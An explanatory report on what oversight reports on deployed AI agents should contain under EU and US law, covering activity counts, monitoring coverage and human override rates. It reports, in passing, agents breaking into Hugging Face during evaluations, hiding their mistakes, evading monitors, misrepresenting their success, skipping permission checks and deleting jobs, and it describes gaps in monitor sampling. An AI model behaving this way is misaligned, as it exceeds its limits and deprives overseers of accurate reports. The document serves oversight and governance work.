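# Oversight Reports on Deployed AI Agents, and the Powers of the Bodies That Receive Them

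## Who reports on AI agents, to whom, and what the law now requires

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code, sending messages, changing records or moving money. It usually chains many such steps together with little human involvement. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Panai, Feliciano and colleagues, 2026) describes companies using agents at scale for work ranging from customer service and recruitment to clinical decision support and managing critical infrastructure. Boards, outside evaluators and regulators increasingly ask for regular reports on this work as it moves from employees to software. It is not yet settled what those reports should contain or what their recipients can do about a bad one.

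The term "agent" has no precise boundary. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an entry in its help pages on the EU's AI law, gives a minimum definition in which an agent takes in information from its environment and executes actions that may affect that environment. The Commission's example of an action is a function call, a structured request that makes another piece of software do something. An action is therefore one use of a tool by an agent, the smallest unit that a report can count. An irreversible action is one whose effect nobody can undo with reasonable effort or expense, such as a payment that has left the account.

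*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a small experiment that shows why the counting matters. In 2025 Anthropic had its Claude model run a shop in its office. Claude found suppliers and adjusted its stock to demand, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them, and the shop lost money. Every order, price change and discount was an action, and few would have stood out in a log, but the loss appeared in the total. A later version did much better in Anthropic's offices, then lost more than $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*. It gave away a PlayStation 5 there, which is harder to reverse than a low price.

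An agent usually involves at least two organisations, a provider that develops and supplies the AI system and a deployer that uses it in its own work. Often another company has trained the general-purpose model the agent is built on. Gardhouse and colleagues stress that knowledge is spread unevenly among these organisations. Model developers have the technical expertise, deployers know the setting, and some risks appear only once someone connects a particular model to particular tools in a particular place, so no single organisation can write a full report alone.

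A company can also be both provider and deployer, as when an AI company uses its own agents for research. Under the EU's AI law, a firm that repurposes a general-purpose system for a use the law treats as high-risk becomes its provider and takes on a provider's duties. The original supplier must then cooperate. Under an amendment the EU adopted in mid-2026, it must hand over documentation and information about known failure modes, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should adapt the system in that way.

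An imaginary insurer uses an agent to decide 100,000 claims a quarter. The agent reads each file, checks the policy, may write to the customer, and decides what to pay. In 1,000 cases, or 1%, the decision involves an irreversible action, such as a payment the insurer could not recover. Human review happens before decisions take effect, so a reviewer can still stop a mistake. Claims and actions are counted separately. If the agent makes ten tool calls per claim, it takes a million actions a quarter, most of them trivial look-ups.

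### Three kinds of oversight body

The body closest to the insurer's AI agent is the insurer's own board, or one of its committees. The board can replace the executive who runs claims or have the agent switched off immediately. But nearly everything the board knows about the agent comes from the managers it is supposed to supervise.

An outside assessor is an auditor or evaluator who is part of neither the organisation's management nor the state, and who often works by invitation, on terms the organisation has agreed to. For example, David Rein of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*).

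The law requires reports to public authorities. In the EU, these are the national market surveillance authorities, which enforce product rules, and the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. One agent can fall under both. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law called the Digital Omnibus, makes the AI Office the only supervisor of a provider that develops both the model and the system built on it, with exceptions such as AI in regulated products. A customer like the insurer stays under its national authority. So if the agent causes a serious incident, the provider reports to the AI Office, which passes the information to the authority of the country where the provider is based. The authority in the insurer's country may have to rely on the insurer to learn of the incident.

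A body's legal power over an AI agent may not match how much it knows about the agent. An assessor who works on site might read every log but be able only to object in writing, while a regulator that can order the agent stopped might see only one page of totals a quarter. Legal powers, from inspection to fines, vary a great deal between bodies, but how well a body can use any of them depends on the information it has.

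### What the EU AI Act asks of deployers and providers

The EU AI Act of 2024 is the broadest law in the field, but most of its duties apply only to high-risk systems. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that a system is high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or if its intended use falls in one of eight listed areas, which include education and the administration of justice. These criteria are hard to apply to agents that can do almost anything. Draft guidelines that the Commission published in May 2026 would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer alone would not be enough if the rest of the material contradicted it.

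The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the insurer's duties as a deployer if its agent is high-risk. The insurer must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it. It must monitor the agent according to the provider's instructions and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the agent presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must tell the provider and the authority without undue delay and suspend use. If it identifies a serious incident, it must immediately tell the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

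All of these reports are made only when something goes wrong. The only periodic report in the article is an annual one on the use of biometric systems that identify people after the event. The article doesn't require the insurer to tell anyone how many claims the agent decided, how often reviewers overruled it or how often it was wrong. It gives even less detail for financial institutions, because a firm that follows the internal-governance rules of EU financial law counts as having met the monitoring duty. What an insurer under those rules monitors therefore depends on its sector's law.

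Practitioners have started to specify what counts as evidence of oversight. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns smaller firms that "an organizational chart is not an oversight control." The evidence it recommends is a named reviewer, the authority to decide, a trigger for stepping in, a route for escalation, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally. This is sensible advice, but such evidence would show that somebody is in charge, not whether the reviewer catches the agent's mistakes.

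Article 72, reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72* page, requires the provider to set up a monitoring system in proportion to the risks. The provider must actively collect and analyse data on the AI system's performance throughout its lifetime, including data that deployers may supply. The European Commission's *Recital 155* page adds that, where relevant, the analysis should cover interaction with other AI systems, which matters for agents that pass work to one another. This monitoring produces a file that the provider keeps, but no regular report to anybody. Until July 2026 the Commission could impose a common template for the monitoring plan. The European Union removed that power to give providers more flexibility, and asked instead for guidance with a voluntary template.

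Article 73 covers serious incidents, which the Act defines as events in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, a provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after it or the deployer learns of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The provider may file an incomplete report first if a complete one follows. It must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could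 spoil the evidence.

The article sets exact deadlines but specifies almost nothing about what a report must contain. The European Commission's draft guidance comes with a reporting template, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents*. The guidance itself, *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), lists early warning of harmful patterns and clear accountability among the purposes of the duty. Early warning is harder to get from a duty like this one than accountability is. If the insurer's agent slightly underpaid ten thousand customers, each case would probably fall below the threshold, and nobody would have to report the pattern.

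### When the duties start

The Digital Omnibus also moved the timetable. EU lawmakers explained in its preamble that the technical standards and the national authorities meant to supervise compliance were both late.

| Date | What starts or falls due |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | General application of the AI Act, wherever no other date is set |
| 2 September 2027 | Commission guidance and voluntary template for providers' monitoring plans |
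| 2 December 2027 | Main high-risk duties, including Article 26, for the eight listed areas of use |
| 2 August 2028 | The same duties for AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones |

Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter from the postponed duties, and the Omnibus gives them no new date. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), from a think tank on privacy, confirms that the general date applies except where there are specific dates. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, an entry in a database of digital regulation, concludes that providers of AI in many regulated products have had to monitor their systems and report incidents since 2 August 2026. But Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, is also postponed, apart from one paragraph.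 A provider could argue that it has no high-risk system to monitor until December 2027 at the earliest, and the Omnibus's explanation of the timetable does not rule out that argument.

Some agents may stay outside the Act for longer. If a high-risk system is already on the market when the main duties begin, the Act applies to its operators only if the system's design changes significantly after that date, with the exception for public authorities shown in the table. This rule is easy to apply to a medical device that stays the same for a decade. But an agent may get a new model or new tools every few months, so much will depend on which updates count as significant.

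### Reports from the developers of the most capable models

Separate rules cover the companies that build the most advanced models, and these rules come closer to regular reporting. According to Charnock and colleagues, California's SB 53 requires such developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models and to submit quarterly summaries of the assessments. Internal use is a natural target because these companies now run agents on their own research, code and training data, where no customer would notice a fault. Charnock and colleagues also name New York's RAISE Act among the laws that call for periodic non-public reports to regulators.

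The EU's counterpart is a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. A company that signs it writes a model report, which must describe how people have used the model and will use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. Gardhouse and colleagues write that complying with the code brings a presumption of conformity with the Act, but the preamble of the Digital Omnibus states that providers may rely on a code that has passed assessment without gaining that presumption. The code is more specific than the Act about agents. Signatories must test models as people will use them, with tools attached, and must always assess four risks, including loss of control.

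Yet neither SB 53 nor the code specifies what a developer should disclose about its internal deployments, as Charnock and colleagues point out. Two summaries could both meet California's requirement and have no figure in common. To make summaries comparable, Charnock and colleagues propose asking developers questions such as whether agents usually run without human steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days, and what proportion of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews. They concede that the answers could expose trade secrets or help an attacker, so they would send the sensitive parts only to regulators and trusted third parties. Their case rests on argument, since no company has yet reported in this format.

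These duties apply to the developer of the model inside the insurer's agent, not to the insurer. The developer might mention insurance claims in its report as one use among hundreds, if at all.

### How far monitoring methods have come

Gaps in the law would matter less if practitioners already agreed on what to measure. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, set out to learn whether they do. The work, published in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4, comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US government's standards body. Its AI centre held three workshops in April and May 2025, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers then sorted the participants' remarks by theme, and the team sorted passages from the papers in the same way. Six categories of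 monitoring came out:

- functionality: whether the system continues to work as intended
- operational: whether the service stays consistent across its infrastructure
- human factors: whether the system is transparent to people and its outputs are of high quality
- security: whether it withstands attacks and misuse
- compliance: whether it follows the relevant laws and standards
- large-scale impacts: whether its wider effects are good for people

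Rao and colleagues call best practices, validated methods and even common terminology "nascent". One workshop participant said, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." Participants mostly knew what they wanted to track on functionality but lacked good methods, while on compliance they were still asking what to track, which is unsurprising given how little the laws specify. Human factors, the category closest to the insurer's reviewers, took up a larger share of the workshop remarks than of the literature, and Rao and colleagues suspect that researchers have neglected it. Participants also worried about how human checking could keep pace when a system spreads quickly to new users. According to the literature, activity logs may also contain personal data that cannot legally be shared without consent.

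Rao and colleagues collected opinions and passages from papers but did not test any monitoring method. Their count of remarks shows what people talked about, which may differ from what goes wrong. The workshops also predate the agents of 2026, although faster and more independent systems are unlikely to have made monitoring easier. Several participants did not know what anyone was supposed to do once monitoring had found an anomaly, which is a more basic problem than choosing metrics.

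## The case for reporting what agents do: actions, autonomy and reach

The case for activity measures is that an oversight body needs to know how many agents are running, what they can access and how long they act alone before it can judge a count of their errors. If a board learns that its AI agent made 12 wrong payments last quarter, that would be a good result out of 100,000 payments and a terrible one out of 50. The board also needs to know how large a payment the agent could have made, and how long it could have gone on paying before anyone looked.

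A clean incident record is no substitute for a report of what an agent can do. Suppose one agent can refund up to €50, another can move €5 million, and neither has yet made a mistake. Their incident reports would be identical, but a sensible board would want much tighter controls on the second.

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) makes an early version of the argument. It uses "visibility" to mean information about where, why, how and by whom AI agents are used, and compares this to what shareholders need to know about managers. The paper argues for visibility partly because some harms are slow and spread out. If a hiring agent is slightly biased, each decision may look fine on its own, and the damage may become obvious only when someone looks at many decisions together. The same is true of the insurer that slightly underpays ten thousand customers. The paper examines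 three sources of visibility: identifiers that tell other parties they are dealing with an agent, real-time monitoring, and activity logs. It does not recommend adopting them immediately, partly because of the risks to privacy.

Agents' actions are easier to record than employees' because, as Noam Kolt points out in *Governing AI Agents* (2025), developers can design agents to log their own activities automatically and in detail. But agents work too fast and on too large a scale for ordinary monitoring, so an organisation can easily end up with complete logs that nobody has read.

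### What to count, and out of what

Most activity measures are simple counts. The hard part is choosing the denominator, the total that each count is a share of.

| Measure | What the organisation counts | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Agents in service | Agents that ran during the quarter, including any that other agents started | None: a total for each task |
| Actions by type | Tool calls that read, write, send, pay or delete | All tool calls |
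| Irreversible share | Irreversible tool calls | All tool calls and, separately, all cases |
| Time without human involvement | Minutes from when an agent starts until it stops or a person steps in | All such stretches of work: median and extreme percentiles |
| Permissions held | Agents able to pay, delete or send data outside, and up to what limit | All agents in service |
| Blocked attempts | Actions that a control stopped | All attempts that passed through the control |
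| Monitoring coverage | Actions that the organisation both logs and checks | All actions, including those on systems without logs |

The rate of irreversible actions by the insurer's agent depends heavily on the denominator. Such actions occur in 1% of its claims, but if each of those claims involves just one, they make up only 0.1% of its million tool calls. If an update made the agent look things up twice as often, the share of tool calls would fall to about 0.05%, even though the agent made the same number of payments. A report should therefore give the raw count and both shares.

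Reports on how long an agent works without a person should include a high percentile, such as the 99.9th, as well as the median. The longest stretches of work could triple in length without changing the median. Only one stretch in a thousand is longer than the 99.9th percentile, but if the insurer's agent handles each claim in one stretch, that is 100 claims a quarter.

Even counting agents is hard, because an agent can start others to do parts of its work. Chan and colleagues warned in 2024 that nobody had a method for determining when this had happened. Tool calls are a steadier unit than agents, because with the same workload, one company could report one agent and another fifty, depending on how they count the agents started by other agents.

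Reports should list an agent's permissions separately from its actions, because a log shows only the permissions the agent has used. If an agent could delete the claims database but has never tried, the log won't show that it could.

Counts of blocked attempts are the easiest of these figures to misread. A rise may mean that the agent is trying more forbidden things or that the control has become better at spotting them, and a zero may mean that the counter is off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap, from May 2025 to April 2026, in filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's report, the setting that disabled the filters also disabled the record of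 what they would have flagged. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse. These were conversations with contractors rather than agent actions, but the same fault in an agent's controls would give the board a count of zero even if the agent had tried forbidden things.

### Anthropic's study of agents in use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports figures of this kind for agents built on its Claude models, using two sources. The first is the company's public API, which other firms' software uses to access Claude. It covers thousands of customers, but Anthropic can't reliably tell which requests belong to the same piece of work. So it took a random sample of 998,481 single tool calls and had Claude classify each one, using the instructions and conversation that came before it. The second source is Claude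 Code, Anthropic's own coding agent. Anthropic can follow whole sessions there, but only for one product, which people use overwhelmingly for software.

In the API sample, 80% of tool calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of calls. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but that is still about 8,000 actions. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of all calls, and no other field accounted for more than a few percentage points.

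Anthropic measured how long each Claude Code turn lasted, from when Claude started working until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months, and almost every other percentile below the 99th also stayed roughly the same. But the 99.9th percentile nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. A report that gave only the median would not have shown this increase.

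The rise was smooth, even when new models came out. Anthropic infers that better models were not the only cause, and that users were probably also learning to trust the agent with more ambitious work. After mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and people may have returned from holiday hobby projects to narrower tasks at work. Turn length also depends on speed. A faster model can do the same work in less time, and so can an agent that splits the work among helpers. A board that sees turn length fall should ask whether people are supervising the agent more closely or the agent has become faster.

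### How far those figures can be trusted

The 73% figure could overstate or understate the true extent of human oversight. When Anthropic checked Claude's classifications by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. For example, a message that an agent is moderating contains a person's words, even though that person is not supervising anything. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as an upper bound. That bound applies only to involvement visible in the data, and a customer's staff may review the agent's work later in systems that Anthropic can't see.

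The average also covers very different kinds of work. Some form of human involvement appeared in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67% of calls on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler or searching for unknown security flaws. Mistakes on the complex tasks would probably be harder to notice.

Looking at actions one at a time can also miss harm that builds up over a series of harmless steps, as it did in Claude's money-losing office shop. The sampling method gives more weight to agents that take many steps, so a coding agent that edits files all day counts for far more than one that makes a single large payment. Anthropic could not tell whether the cryptocurrency trades in its data took place, and it believes that many of the riskiest-looking actions were security tests. To protect privacy, it also left out groups of similar actions that came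 from too few customers, so the results would omit a dangerous use that only two or three firms have adopted.

The data came from a single provider, and agents built on other companies' models may behave differently. But many of the other problems arise because Anthropic sees its customers' agents from outside. The insurer could link every tool call to a claim, and could look up whether a payment went out instead of relying on a model's estimate. Anthropic's percentages are therefore a poor benchmark for the insurer, but its list of measures is a good starting point.

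Later data cover more time but don't replace the study. Anthropic has since analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, from October 2025 to April 2026, mainly to learn how people direct the agent and whether they need coding experience. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), a study by two Georgetown University researchers of agents that broke their limits, reports that single agents worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours in four of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests. These tests are not comparable with customers' coding sessions, so they don't extend the earlier trend. They do suggest that 45 minutes is a very dated guide to how long an agent can keep working by itself.

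### Activity that no monitor checked

An organisation can count only what it records, and it has to examine those records to notice misbehaviour. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it was monitoring 99.9% of its internal coding traffic for signs of misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what its developers or users want. Another AI model read what each agent saw and did, and passed the more serious cases to people for review within 30 minutes. The unmonitored traffic, under 0.1%, came mainly from custom or local set-ups.

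Four months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during cybersecurity evaluations. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that monitors had covered many of its major training runs and "a significant majority" of internal coding agent use, but did not run on these evaluations. This is consistent with the 99.9% figure, which was a share of coding traffic. A board that took it to cover all of OpenAI's agents would have been badly wrong. Any coverage figure should come with a list of the activities it excludes.

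OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This supports wider monitoring, though the estimate probably overstates the monitor's performance a little, because OpenAI had used lessons from the investigation to improve its detection of this kind of behaviour. For models at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol, the company now requires monitoring of written reasoning in all training and evaluations that involve tools.

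In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), Anthropic acknowledges a similar gap. Its monitoring work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. It had watched some high-risk evaluations in real time, but mostly it only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. It has since extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of its most advanced agents.

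According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's August risk report gives separate sampling rates for different kinds of internal traffic. One monitor reads all outputs with extended reasoning from common agent set-ups. A second monitor, which also reads the instructions the agent received, covers 25% of high-impact tool calls from common coding agents, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic that involves tools and 0.02% of everything else. After a further filter, about 50 cases a week reach human researchers.

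If the sampling is random, a single bad action in the 0.2% group has a one in 500 chance of reaching the monitor, which must then recognise it. The action would have to happen about 350 times before the chance of sampling it at least once reached one half. At a 25% sampling rate, three times would be enough. A low sampling rate can therefore work for frequent, minor faults. If the insurer's agent underpaid ten thousand customers, a 0.2% sample of claims would contain about 20 of them. But the same sample would almost certainly miss a single disastrous payment. The insurer could check all 1,000 of its irreversible decisions with less effort than checking 2% of its claims.

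Lemieux and Abouzeid describe several cases in which the first count was too low. In the training runs behind two of OpenAI's reported cases, monitors covered 20% of samples. In one of these cases, agents wrote themselves instructions to hide mistakes, which the monitor detected six weeks later. Anthropic's first scan of its cybersecurity tests missed one of the four break-ins. The company's own post of 31 August fits that account, since it still refers to the three incidents it had reported in July.

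Unmonitored activity is rarely a random sample of the whole. It consists of evaluations, unusual set-ups and staff whose use nobody logs. If a monitor examines a random 20% of activity, an analyst can multiply what it finds by five, but no multiplier can correct for a part of the organisation that has no records. At Anthropic, according to ai.rud.is, one unlogged agent started helpers that skipped permission checks, and staff learned of them only after one had deleted a large number of computing jobs.

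Logs alone are not enough either. Lemieux and Abouzeid quote OpenAI's estimate that reviewing "petabytes of agent activity logs" would take months. Outsiders have sometimes found activity before the company told the public about it. Researchers discovered about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a dormant German wiki, and the company then acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI may well have known about the posts, so they are better evidence of incomplete disclosure than of incomplete monitoring. Transluce, an independent research lab, used public records to move the earliest known activity of this kind from May back to March 2026.

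These cases do not show how much activity goes unseen in general, because Lemieux and Abouzeid could include only incidents that someone had noticed and made public. But they do suggest that any deployer can check its monitoring by comparing the agent's log with a record that the agent's systems do not produce. The insurer's bank, for example, lists every payment that leaves the account. If the bank lists 1,040 payments and the agent's log lists 1,000, the insurer has found either a gap in its monitoring or payments from another source, and it needs to find out which.

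### Why volume is not enough, and why other measures need it

None of these measures shows whether the agent was right. The insurer could report 100,000 claims, tight permissions and complete monitoring while paying a fifth of its customers the wrong amount. Anthropic's count of irreversible actions has the same gap, since an email to a customer counts the same whether its contents are true or false. Large volumes can even mislead a board by making an agent look productive.

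The objection is correct, so activity measures can't be used to judge the quality of an agent's work. But some decisions don't depend on quality. A board can cap the size of a payment, or forbid payments from a system that keeps no logs, without knowing the error rate and before anything has gone wrong.

Activity counts also let regulators work out how often problems occur. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* covers 8,600 real coding sessions and finds severe cases of agents evading monitors in about 2% of them, and severe cases of agents misrepresenting their success in about another 2%, or roughly 170 sessions each. A regulator who knew only that there were 170 cases could not tell whether the fault was rare or routine.

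The same problem arises when comparing two models. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran cybersecurity evaluations in which agents took 19 unsanctioned actions. Lemieux and Abouzeid single out the institute's report as the only one in their collection that gives the number of attempts as well as the number of failures. The 19 actions came from 10 of 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them in 43 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol took two in 35, and the remaining 44 runs produced none. Mythos 5 therefore took about seven times as many per run as GPT-5.6 Sol, although a few bad runs could account for much of the difference. If the institute had published only each model's total, readers could not have ruled out that the gap came from testing Mythos 5 more often.

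## The case for reporting human overrides, and what an override rate can show

An override is the most direct evidence of human control over an AI agent, because it means a person reviewed the agent's proposed decision and replaced it with their own. Activity counts don't provide this evidence. The insurer could truthfully report that its staff had reviewed all 100,000 claims, but if they never changed a decision, the board would have to conclude that either the agent made no mistakes or nobody was really reviewing its decisions.

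Regulators enforcing laws that require human oversight need evidence that people exercise it. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, disregard or override its output, stop it, and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation even when other information contradicts it. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, points out that a regulator cannot directly observe whether people are able to do these things. Bauer, who runs a compliance advisory firm, considers training and other visible procedures a poor proxy for that ability. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, likewise warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control. A record of overrides is better evidence, because it shows that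 people have used the button and that the organisation accepted the result.

Overrides are also easy to count, since a claims system normally stores both the agent's proposal and the final decision. A rise in overrides can give an early warning. If the same reviewers handle the same kinds of claim but override 6% of decisions in the week after a model update, up from 2%, the insurer has good reason to withdraw the update before it knows what went wrong.

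### What counts as an override

An override is a human decision that rejects, changes or reverses what an agent did or proposed. The override rate is the number of overrides divided by the number of agent decisions that a human reviewed. If the insurer's staff review only 5,000 flagged claims, a rate of 2% describes only those 5,000. Several other events look like overrides in a log, and nobody can interpret a total that combines them.

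| Event | Example at the insurer | Override? | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | A reviewer accepts a proposed payment | No | Decisions sent for approval |
| Interruption | A supervisor stops the agent halfway through a file | Only if the supervisor rejects or changes its work | Stretches of agent work |
| Override before effect | A reviewer turns a refusal into a payment before the letter goes out | Yes | Decisions reviewed in advance |
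| Reversal afterwards | An internal check finds an underpayment and the insurer tops it up | Yes | Decisions checked afterwards |
| Reversal on appeal | A customer complains and wins | Yes | Appeals decided and, separately, all decisions |
| Pause begun by the agent | The agent asks which version of a policy applies | No | Stretches of agent work |

Timing matters most for irreversible actions. Overriding a decision before it takes effect uses some of the insurer's staff time, but reversing it afterwards may be worthless if the money has gone.

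Appeals are the least complete record of mistakes. Green (2021) objects in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that a right to human review after an automated decision puts the burden on people the decision has already harmed, many of whom lack the knowledge or means to use that right. Customers the insurer overpaid are even less likely to appeal. Forty successful appeals out of 100,000 claims might therefore mean that there were very few errors, or that there were many that nobody contested.

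### Approvals, interruptions and pauses in practice

Anthropic's data on Claude Code show how far these counts can diverge. By default, users must approve each action, but they can switch to automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions this had risen to over 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Whether people appear to supervise more or less as they gain experience therefore depends on whether a report counts interruptions or approvals.

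Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop checking every step and instead watch the work, stepping in when something needs redirecting. It concludes that regulators should not require human approval of every action, because this would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, includes a figure that supports this conclusion. Users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, so a board can learn very little from one more approval.

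Anthropic sells the agent, and its data don't establish that people interrupt at the right moments. Only 32% of interruptions were to supply missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had received enough help to continue alone. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder work, which needs more human input, and that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test it before release. A claims reviewer can't test a decision in this way.

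Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. The most common reason for pausing, at 35%, was to offer a choice between approaches, while 11% of pauses were to get approval before acting. These pauses are useful, but an agent that is confidently wrong won't pause. A report should list them separately from human overrides, because combining the two would overstate how often staff stepped in.

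Even a clear trend in human interventions can be hard to interpret. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The agent seems to have improved and needed less help, although Claude itself classified the sessions as successes or failures. Interventions would also have fallen in the same way if reviewers had grown tired.

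### Two insurers with the same override rate

Overrides come from two sources, because reviewers correct some wrong decisions and also change some right ones. Let e be the agent's error rate, d the catch rate, which is the share of wrong decisions that reviewers correct, and f the share of correct decisions that they override needlessly. The override rate r is then:

r = e·d + (1 − e)·f

The first term is the share of all reviewed decisions that were overridden with good reason, and the second is the share that were overridden needlessly. A board that knows only r cannot work out the three unknowns from this one equation.

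Suppose that two insurers each have staff review 100,000 claims, and both report an override rate of 2%.

| | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent errors | 5,000 | 500 |
| Errors that reviewers correct | 1,900 | 450 |
| Catch rate (d) | 38% | 90% |
| Needless overrides | 100 | 1,550 |
| All overrides | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Override rate (r) | 2% | 2% |
| Agent errors that remain | 3,100 | 50 |

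A's agent is ten times as error-prone as B's, and A's reviewers miss most of its mistakes, so 62 times as many agent errors get through at A as at B. A's board could not tell this from the 2% override rate.

But if each needless override at B replaced a right decision with a wrong one, B would finish the quarter with 1,600 wrong decisions, more than three times as many as it would have had without review. On the same assumption, A's careless reviewers would still have cut errors from 5,000 to 3,200. If all errors are equally harmful, review reduces the total harm only when more than half of the overrides are justified. That share is 95% at A and 22.5% at B.

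B's caution could still be worthwhile if its 450 corrections stopped large, irreversible payments and most of its needless overrides only involved asking customers for another document, but the board can't tell from the override rate whether this was the case either.

### How to tell the two apart

The insurers could start by checking the outcome of each override, or of a random sample. A second qualified person would look at the claim without knowing which decision came from the agent and which from the reviewer. Out of 200 overrides at each insurer, this person would find about 190 justified at A and about 45 at B. On its own, this check makes A look excellent, because A's reviewers are nearly always right when they step in and the sample excludes the 3,100 errors they missed.

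Seeded cases fill that gap. Each contains a known error and is placed among the real cases to see whether the reviewer catches it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) calls these cases canaries and regards a missed one as direct evidence of degraded judgement. If each insurer planted 200, A's reviewers would catch about 76 and B's about 180, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

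The two checks can also be combined to estimate how many errors the agent made. Dividing the justified overrides by the catch rate gives 1,900 / 0.38 = 5,000 errors at A and 450 / 0.9 = 500 at B. A random sample of the agent's decisions should give roughly the same estimate. If the sample's estimate is much higher, the planted errors were probably easier to spot than the real ones.

An insurer that builds its seeded cases only from errors its reviewers caught last year will overestimate the catch rate, because those are the kinds of error its reviewers catch. It should also use errors that surfaced later, through internal checks or appeals. It must make sure that no planted payment can leave the account. And it should keep seeded cases rare, since reviewers who see a blatant mistake every hour will be more alert than usual.

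Review time is a cruder test, but a board can apply it with almost no new data. If four reviewers each work 450 hours in the quarter, they have about 65 seconds for each of the 100,000 claims, before subtracting breaks and meetings. They can't read a long medical file in that time, whatever the override rate. *Check the box!*, a 2023 experiment on AI-based hiring, found that the quality of people's decisions was affected by how intensively they verified the system's suggestions.

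A more demanding method is to have reviewers decide before they see the agent's answer. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a 2026 medical review, recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI result and the final decision, and checking for changes from right to wrong as well as from wrong to right. If the insurer did this for every claim, it would lose most of the time it hoped to save, but it could do it for a few hundred.

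Mitchell and colleagues warn that tracking reviewers in these ways is workplace surveillance, and that managers could reuse the data to judge individual performance. They also cite Goodhart's law, that a measure loses its value once people start aiming for it. For example, a reviewer whose bonus depends on catching seeded cases will learn to recognise them. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that deployers respond to a miss with a break, a change of task or retraining.

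### How often people miss a machine's mistakes

Bauer illustrates automation bias with a randomised crossover experiment on 40 clinicians. Each clinician examined the same 200 knee scans for a torn ligament twice, at least two weeks apart, once with an AI diagnosis on the screen and once without. The AI raised their average accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%. But of the 290 mistakes they made with its help, 132 (45.5%) were on scans they judged correctly without the AI and got wrong after seeing a wrong AI diagnosis.

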